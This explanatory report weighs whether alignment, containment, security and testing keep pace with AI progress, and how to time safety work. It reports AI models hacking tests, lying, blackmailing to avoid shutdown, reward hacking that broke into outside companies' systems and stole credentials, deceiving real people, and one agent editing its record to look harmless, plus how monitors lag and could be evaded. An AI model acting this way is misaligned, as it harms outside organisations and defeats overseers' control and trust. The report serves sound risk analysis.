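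The results of scaling up reinforcement learning support the optimists more than the pessimists. At first, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often hacked its test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of the time would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which in his words "didn't age well". Anthropic's audits found that Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and that Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on alignment. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

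Both camps can agree that current models mostly do as people ask. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He would even find it a close call to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human. But he is still very worried about future models. Another year of well-behaved models would be good news, but it wouldn't settle this dispute, because Hubinger and Leike would expect it anyway.

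### Competition and the resources for alignment

Competition may reduce the time developers spend on alignment. If a company delays a model for three months to investigate a strange result, its rivals can win over its customers in the meantime. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI quoted in Transformer, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

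On the other hand, customers don't want a coding agent that cheats on its tests, so companies can make money by fixing failures that customers notice. The simultaneous improvement at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fits this well. Competition gives companies much less reason to look for failures that customers can't see, or that would appear only in models far more capable than today's. Both kinds matter most to the argument for urgency.

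Outsiders can't reliably work out what share of the leading companies' money, staff and chips goes to alignment. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as alignment work, since a fix for reward hacking is also product development. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team, co-led by Leike, that worked on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year. Cheng noticed in November 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals had no goal for alignment. Anthropic clearly does a lot of alignment work despite the omission, but outsiders have no target to check it against.

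Alignment can keep pace with other AI research even if it gets a small share of the effort. If a company always gives alignment 5% of its research effort and the total triples, alignment effort triples too. Alignment then falls behind only if it gets harder faster than other research does, or if AI speeds up other research more.

### What happens when AI does the alignment research

Anthropic has published two trials of AI as an alignment researcher in 2026. The first tested ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Two people spent seven days improving the most promising methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the performance gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% of it in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace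 and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they all shared a forum. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical, and that alignment now has far more promising ideas than people to work on them.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. Both models in the trial were tiny by current standards, with four billion and half a billion parameters, and a method that works for one small pair may not work for others.

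The August trial tested that weakness. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and repeated the process to improve benchmark scores.

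For all ten failures, the best methods greatly reduced the problem while largely preserving the model's abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers did worse, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, which is very little for a research project, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI can do this work well and cheaply than that it does the work better than people.

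AI can also speed up theory when a computer can check the result. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the start-up Resolution had agents write about 600,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000. The agents worked from a 112-page plan that they had written with a person and that closely followed existing proofs. Resolution hopes to use the mathematics to study how training shapes what a model does in new situations.

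All three projects could judge their work with a score or a proof checker, but much of alignment research has neither. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it. The last kind, conceptual research, includes designing good benchmarks and is the hardest to automate because there is no verifiable sign of progress. If AI automates experiments first, it could produce many solutions to the failures people already know how to measure. Training a system hard against a flawed measure could even leave it worse aligned than following the researchers' best judgment would.

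Chen and colleagues similarly regard their task as comparatively safe to hand over to AI because a benchmark measures whether a fix works. They cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous when fallible humans have to judge their work. Results from METR's judgment tasks and Epoch AI's staff tasks also suggest that AI is weaker at this kind of work.

Leike replies that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. He argues that they could still understand the model's work, because alignment research is their own field, and that the model could solve the problem if people can. If it lacks research taste, it can try many ideas and filter the results. Leike adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

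But Leike also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on training AI for tasks that are hard to grade, despite much effort. Time is a poor measure of what taste contributes, since someone can choose the wrong problem in five minutes and waste a year on it. A reader commenting on his post adds that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Judgment calls also come up throughout the job, from choosing what to plot to deciding which oddity to mention, so people can't check only the hard parts and trust the rest.

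### How far apart the assessments are

Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Developers can combine approaches, so the overall odds may be better. Three approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works if their failures were independent, but only 40% if they all failed in the same circumstances. Many of the approaches rely on people or trusted models being able to judge a stronger model's work, so a figure near 40% is more plausible than one near 78%. Christiano hopes that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

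Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now chief scientist at Resolution, is more pessimistic. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause now. He uses this rough figure to express that several basic disputes about AI safety are still open, and he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them before it is too late to change course.

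The essay supports acting under uncertainty better than it supports the 50% figure. Ignorance about an outcome doesn't by itself make it 50% likely, and someone equally ignorant who listed four possible outcomes instead of two might say 25%. Irving's point about timing doesn't depend on the figure.

| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
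| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takes over within the next year |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, if the world makes a serious effort |
| David Dalrymple, a programme director at a UK research agency | 5–8% | AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment |

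Christiano's figures come from Patel's interview, and Transformer reports the last two estimates and Amodei's. The estimates can't be averaged because they refer to different events, periods and conditions. Christiano's is probably the most alarming, although it is far below Irving's, because it covers only one year and he expects significantly more than 10% if companies go ahead at full speed without serious precautions. Dalrymple's estimate was 40–50% until January 2026, so a well-informed person's estimate can change by a factor of about six when the evidence is this indirect.

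Greenblatt's estimate matters most for policy because he thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They are criticising the present level of effort, so someone could agree with them and still share Leike's view that the problem looks solvable.

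### Two clocks

Let T be the number of years until dangerous AI arrives, and N the number of years of work that alignment still needs at today's pace. For the optimistic plan to have alignment ready in time, AI must speed up the work by an average factor of at least N / T. If AI did part of the work instantly and the rest still went at today's pace, the rest could make up at most T / N of the total.

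| Years until dangerous AI | If alignment needs 6 years: speed-up needed | Most that can stay at today's pace | If alignment needs 20 years: speed-up needed | Most that can stay at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 times | 17% | 20 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3 times | 33% | 10 times | 10% |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 67% | 5 times | 20% |
| 8 | None | All of it | 2.5 times | 40% |

If six years of alignment work remain and there are only two years to do it, AI has to make the research three times as fast on average. If AI helped only in the second year, researchers would have to do five years' work in that year. And if half of the work were conceptual research that AI couldn't speed up, that half alone would take three years, so alignment would be at least a year late.

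Leike gives a rough starting point for the speed-up. Around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools are worth as much as 100 without them, the tools multiply each person's output by 1.33. The 10% answer implies a multiplier of 1.11. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but N is measured from today's pace, so the required speed-up has to come on top of that improvement.

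The table holds the date fixed, but AI that speeds up alignment research would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is three years away and alignment is six. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in a year and a half and alignment in three years. Alignment is still late, though by a year and a half instead of three years. To be ready in time, alignment has to speed up at least twice as much as capabilities. Cotton-Barratt expects largely the same AI abilities to automate experiments in both fields, and expects conceptual work to be harder to automate. Alignment will therefore probably speed up less unless somebody intervenes.

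Companies could help alignment keep pace by moving resources to it. Human specialists take years to train, but a company can assign AI agents and chips to a different problem overnight. If it raised alignment's share of both from 5% to 50%, alignment would get ten times as much and capabilities about half as much. Even if the rate of progress grew only with the square root of resources, alignment would advance 3.2 times as fast as before and capabilities 0.73 times as fast, a relative gain of more than fourfold. This would be enough in the example above if every leading company did it, but if only one did, its rivals' progress would still determine when alignment had to be ready.

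The agents also have to be trustworthy enough to do the work, or their human supervisors have to be good enough to catch subtle sabotage and shared mistakes. The plan therefore requires some alignment or control before it can produce more alignment. AI also has to stay near the human level long enough for people to follow what the agents are doing.

Nobody knows N, so a reader has to assign probabilities to it, as with dates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment needs one more year at today's pace, a 40% chance that it needs five and a 30% chance that it needs twenty, and that dangerous AI is two years away. With no further speed-up, the chance that alignment is ready in time is 30%. A threefold speed-up raises it to 70%, but a ninefold one leaves it at 70%, because it supplies only 18 years of work. Someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso would put nearly all the weight on one year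 or less and need no speed-up. Someone who agrees with MIRI would presumably put most of it on twenty years or more, and would then want to delay dangerous AI instead.

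## Judging whether containment, security and testing are keeping pace

If alignment is late, other safeguards have to hold until it is ready. They limit what a model can do and don't require anyone to know what it will pursue. Four of them matter most.

Containment keeps a system in an environment where its owner decides what it can reach, so its mistakes damage only that environment. Security stops outsiders from copying a model's weights or the methods behind it, so the developer controls who runs the model and how. Testing a model before use shows how much other protection it needs, and may catch a dangerous model before anyone depends on it. The power to stop means someone has the authority and the technical means to end a run or withdraw a model quickly.

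Containment, security and testing can each provide more time, but they depend on one another. A company can shut down every copy of a model on its own chips, but not a stolen copy on someone else's. A breach of containment may do little harm if staff notice it within minutes, but a great deal if they take months. Companies rarely pay for strong containment until a test or an accident shows that they need it, and in the summer of 2026 it took accidents to show this.

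### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. In late May an internal team saw an agent break the rules by reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not grasp the significance. Agents first entered an outside system on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's about two days later. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and an OpenAI security alert led staff to the agents on 19 July.

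The agents took a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The Decoder also reports that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, so this was a case of reward hacking that harmed organisations outside OpenAI.

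Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 test runs, staff found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

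The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Some of the actions were aimed at deceiving real people. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no real-world harm, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgment quickly enough.

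| Who ran the tests | First known action against outsiders | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 July | 19 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

The delays in detection are more worrying than the damage. People were able to stop the agents once they knew about them, but finding out took days or months. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour, according to The Decoder. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is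 false. At the same speed, agents could still take about 150 actions in that time.

In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents in July. By late August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring and required it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever models in the stronger Astra class used tools for any other work.

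*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic was investigating a claim that an unauthorised group had used its restricted Mythos model within days of the limited release. A company can cut off such access, but it can't take back stolen weights. In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

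The agents' break-ins became the first test of the EU's AI rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the European Commission had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission is assessing the replies and could open formal investigations in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. But the law exempts research, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these cases. If it doesn't, the EU's rules leave out the research stage, when all the agents' break-ins happened.

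### Why tests are falling behind

A test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only while models fail it. Once a model passes, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm. The developer has to argue instead that the model won't do harm or that the safeguards would stop it, and both claims are much harder to test.

Models are now passing these tests faster than people can create new ones. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of METR's November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the reason is cost, and part is that METR rates tasks by how long they take people. Timing one person on a year-long task takes a year, during which the time horizon would grow tenfold at METR's latest rate. Testers can estimate the human times instead, but Cotra says such guesses are one reason estimates for the best models have become so noisy.

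Companies have the same trouble with their own tests, as Anthropic did with its tests of automated research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

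In a May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It was persuaded partly by its own evaluations and by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The absence of public reports would be weak evidence about a model that a company uses only internally.

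Testing what a model is inclined to do is harder still. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in the incidents. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

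When Anthropic recreated one such situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The drop suggests progress, but these results don't show how the models would behave if they believed the victims were real. In a replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

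Outside assessors could check all this, but only as far as companies let them in. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face incident. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of its AI research. Anthropic has promised METR wide access for at least eight weeks to investigate the break-ins.

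Protecting methods from rivals is a reasonable purpose for those redactions, but it conflicts with another reasonable aim, letting the public check a safety claim. METR's terms partly resolved this conflict because they allowed METR to publish its overall conclusions about risk freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. A legislator would still have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

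### How theft could rule out slowing down

The most serious argument about security is that weak security could undermine a company's decision to be careful. In the interview with Patel, Paul Christiano says that security at the leading AI companies is not strong enough. If a company builds a very powerful system and delays using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, will leak or be stolen, leaving others free to use what the company is holding back. Christiano particularly fears that China will steal the weights in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that American companies will then be unable to slow down even if they see their models getting out of control.

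Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival when it finds signs that its newest model is deceiving its testers. It can work on the problem for six months and still be ahead. If the rival steals the weights and needs a month to put them to use, the company has only that month before the rival is running the same model with the same fault. The company may not know whether the theft has happened. A 50% chance of theft cuts the average time it has to work on the problem from six months to three and a half.

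Christiano concludes that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. The order matters because securing them later can't undo a theft.

A thief would still need chips, and China's shortage means a stolen model would run there on a much smaller scale. This would probably cause a delay, but not necessarily a long one, since a highly capable model could help its new owner use scarce chips better. Stolen weights also go out of date within months at the present pace. Methods stay useful for building the next model, and they are harder to guard because researchers take them along when they change employers. The argument would be weaker if the likely thieves had agreed to slow down too.

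The October intruders did not reach Anthropic's weights, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the company keeps the weights well apart from its business systems. But a start-up with half a day is a much weaker opponent than a state with years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of preventing theft and sabotage of the company's models, and says the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in this and other areas.

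### What the optimists can point to

No catastrophe followed any of these incidents, and the organisations involved disclosed them. OpenAI's disclosure also led to others, since Anthropic might not have looked without it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's cooperation and calling for safety work to be done in the open.

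Responding to the incidents also set back development at OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and still had its largest planned run on hold at the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new monitors that block suspicious actions as they happen. Before the incidents, the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

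Much of what went wrong came from not using existing safeguards. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Companies can therefore make models of roughly today's ability much safer without a scientific breakthrough.

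AI also helps defenders. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. At a minute each, that would have taken one person about 77 working years. OpenAI argues that models good at hacking can find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. But this advantage lasts only while defenders have better models than attackers and install the repairs promptly, and defenders would lose their lead if attackers stole their models.

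### From today's agents to stronger ones

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The summer's events support this view, though they aren't enough to base a forecast on. Agents entered outside systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic first reviewed, and took unsanctioned actions in about one in 12 runs at AISI. The two groups counted somewhat different things, but a gap that large suggests the rate depends heavily on the task, the model and the access it has. A low rate today is therefore poor evidence of how stronger agents will behave with harder tasks and more freedom.

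The incidents also don't show that any model was trying to take over. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence with a hard problem. The events of summer 2026 are consistent with the view that AI will never seek power. People who hold that view should still worry about how late the incidents were noticed, because a reckless system can do harm without seeking power.

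The biggest unknown is how well the safeguards would work against a system that tried to avoid detection. Anthropic's models did not try to hide what they did, which helped investigators reconstruct events. At AISI, one agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. If stronger systems do this well, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows, so few known incidents in 2027 would not be reassuring by themselves. Companies would provide more informative evidence if they had outsiders run agents with secret instructions to evade the monitors, and published how many of these agents they caught and how long it took.

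## Deciding when to act while the date is uncertain

Forecasts for the most capable AI systems run from next year to the second half of the century. This uncertainty is not in itself a reason to act now, although people who want action now often say it is. Someone unsure whether a medicine works may have good reason to take it or to leave it alone, depending on the illness, the price and the side effects. Whether alignment work should start now depends on the same kinds of facts.

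### A rule for starting now

A legislator or funder can put those facts into one inequality. Start now if:

P × R × L > C

- P is the chance that dangerous AI arrives before work begun later could be ready.
- R is how far an early start would reduce the chance of disaster in that case.
- L is the size of the loss.
- C is the extra cost of starting now instead of later.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI arrives soon, and that if it does, starting alignment work now lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points. An early start then has a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, starting now is worth up to $400 billion. That easily justifies a $10 billion programme but not a $1 trillion one.

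| Change to the example | Most that starting now is worth |
|---|---|
| None | $400 billion |
| P is 5% | $100 billion |
| The loss is $10 trillion | $40 billion |
| R is 0.02 points | $4 billion |
| R is zero | Nothing |
| R is minus half a point, because the early work speeds up AI or gives false confidence | Less than nothing: it does $100 billion of harm |

Arguments about AI policy are mostly about P, but the case is more likely to fail because of R. Most forecasters' values of P for the next few years probably lie within a factor of ten or so of one another, whereas R can be thousands of times smaller than two points, or negative. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a 20% forecast is little help in judging whether any particular action would change the odds. For the $10 billion programme, R has to be at least 0.05 points, and anyone who proposes such a programme should be able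 to explain why it would achieve that much.

R depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and the choice is between starting now and starting in two years. Both plans succeed if alignment needs one more year of work, and both fail if it needs twenty. The early start helps only if alignment needs between two and four years, so someone who is sure that the problem is easy, or sure that it is hopeless, should put R near zero.

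Preparation time matters in a similar way. Suppose a testing institute takes two years to build. If work starts now, it opens at the end of 2028, and if work starts in three years, it opens at the end of 2031. In the invented mixture of scenarios used earlier, the chance of top-expert-dominating AI was 20% by the first date and 44% by the second. Starting now therefore determines whether there is an institute when such AI arrives only in the 24% of cases where it arrives between those dates. Putting the full 44% into the rule also counts the 20% of cases in which AI arrives before even the early institute opens, when a half-built institute might help a little or not at all.

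C, the cost of acting now, is also easy to misjudge. If a legislature would fund the same institute in three years anyway, starting now adds only three years of operating expenses and the loss of whatever work the staff would otherwise have done.

### Keeping options open

Economists have a precise version of the idea that people should be careful about choices they can't undo. It comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), they imagined an authority deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. Nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, and clear-cutting it can't be undone.

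A two-period example illustrates the argument. It has the same structure as the one in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* but uses invented numbers. Logging now earns 80 in the first period and 120 in the second. The intact forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it turns out to be worth either 300 or 40, with even odds.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Log now | 80 + 120 | 200 |
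| Promise to preserve the forest for ever | 20 + half of 300 + half of 40 | 190 |
| Wait, find out what the forest is worth, then choose | 20 + half of 300 + half of 120 | 230 |

An authority that compares only the first two rows will log the forest, but waiting is better by 30 because the authority can still log if the forest turns out to be worth little. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that the chance to decide later with better information never has negative value, even to someone who doesn't mind risk, though the income lost by waiting can outweigh it. If the authority learned nothing by waiting, it could expect at most 190 and should have logged at once.

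In AI, the closest parallel to clear-cutting is building a system that nobody could later stop. The forest argument supports delaying that step, provided people use the time to learn something. It supports alignment research less directly, because money spent on research can't be recovered either. Judge Richard Posner's argument about climate change, which Sunstein quotes, fits research better. Posner treats early cuts in emissions as "purchasing an option" to slow warming later at lower cost. Trained researchers and tested ways of shutting systems down are options in that sense. They may turn out to be unnecessary, but they would be very hard to produce in the month they were needed.

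Sunstein objects that both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. Cutting emissions can mean building nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks, and money spent on replacing a power plant early can't be recovered. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility justify spending less on climate change for now. In AI, a government may find it hard to abolish a licensing agency once it has set one up, and if patients die while a useful system is on hold, that loss is permanent. Irreversibility also doesn't matter much by itself, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, as Sunstein points out.

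The objection defeats any rule of taking precautions whenever in doubt, but it doesn't defeat the inequality, because the irreversible costs of acting belong in C. It also helps to separate measures by how hard they are to undo. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. For example, a research grant lapses unless somebody renews it, while a lead handed to a rival may never be recovered. Sunstein himself thinks that the irreversible losses from climate change justify heavy spending to reduce emissions, so he accepts that the comparison can favour precaution.

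### Waiting for a clear sign

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the best-known argument against waiting for more information and acting only once the evidence is clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when they were coughing. In later versions, students on their own responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

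According to Yudkowsky, people in a group look to one another to see whether there is an emergency, while each tries to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially safe because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He argues that AI will produce plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until the dangerous system exists.

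Historically, people close to an invention often couldn't tell that it was near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Outsiders do worse, because an invention arrives when the best-informed people can build it, and most experts are not among them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

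Part of Yudkowsky's 2017 argument has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people had proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has achieved them without any general agreement that AGI was close. Yudkowsky expected that when AGI was near, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. Models now do both, and informed people still give dates for AGI more than twenty years apart. But the embarrassment that Yudkowsky described has largely gone. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, so people no longer need an alarm to make their worry respectable.

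The argument would have been just as persuasive in 1965, when Herbert Simon and others thought that machines would soon do all human work, and anyone who acted on it then would have prepared some sixty years early. Simon was far too optimistic about his own field, unlike Wright and Fermi, who were too pessimistic about theirs. So the absence of an alarm is a good reason not to wait for consensus, but it does not raise P.

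The computer scientist Oren Etzioni takes the opposite view, that certain advances would serve as "canaries", or early warnings of AGI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of his case, replies that canaries help only if they come well before AGI. That is a fair test for any proposed trigger, which must leave enough time for the response.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing triggers in advance. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Starting from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, models would reach a threshold of two working weeks, or 80 hours, at 50% reliability around May 2027 if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and around October 2027 if it doubles every seven. A government could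 use that trigger to call an emergency session of its legislature, but it would be a poor trigger for starting to build an institute that takes two years, because a superhuman AI researcher might arrive within months of the threshold being reached.

### A deadline at 10% instead of 50%

Some people who work on AI risk propose that planners stop treating the median date for AGI as the deadline for alignment, and instead aim to have alignment ready by the date when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 10%. They compare planning around the median to always leaving for the airport with an even chance of catching the plane, which would mean missing half of all flights.

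The AI Futures Project's three August forecasts for an automated coder had medians more than two years apart, but the dates by which they gave a 10% chance all fell in the first half of 2027. For someone planning around a 10% chance, it made little difference which forecast was right.

Ten per cent is an arbitrary figure, though, and the rule for starting now can replace it with a calculated one. The inequality holds whenever P is above C / (R × L). With R at two points and L at $100 trillion, R × L is $2 trillion, which gives a different threshold for each price:

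| Extra cost of starting now | Start if P is above |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% |
| $200 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 50% |

The right threshold is a 10% chance of early AI for a measure that costs a tenth of what it would be worth if AI came early. The threshold should be much lower for cheap research and higher for an expensive halt to development, unless the halt would also reduce the danger by much more than two percentage points.

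The proposal also has a practical weakness. A project that takes three years can't meet a deadline a few months away, so for anyone who accepts the August forecasts, the deadline means only "as soon as possible", which doesn't help a funder choose between projects. Most such deadlines will also pass without the event, since a well-calibrated 10% date comes before it nine times out of ten. Ord (2026) warns in *Broad Timelines* that the public treats any named year as the point when it may start complaining that nothing has happened. Planners who use a 10% date should say every time that they expect it to pass without the event.

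Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, gives a wide range for when transformative AI will arrive. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is fast enough to double the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and he puts 80% of the probability between three and a hundred years away. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from such a range with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Experts consider a quiet year credible, but that doesn't justify ignoring the chance of an eruption.

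### Which work to do early

Even if some work should start at once, other work may be better left until later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord identified five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another.

| Effect | Example | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | A researcher spends ten years on the wrong part of the problem because nobody can yet see its shape | Later work |
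| Course setting | A field finds out that it is training the wrong kind of specialist | Earlier work |
| Self-improvement | A person gets a degree, or an organisation learns to run itself better | Earlier work |
| Growth | Early supporters recruit others, who recruit more | Earlier work |
| Serial depth | Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth | Earlier work |

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific technical research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much in 2014 as it would be later. He was least sure about serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, as a reason to start early, because examples from business suggested that a couple of years' head start was usually enough.

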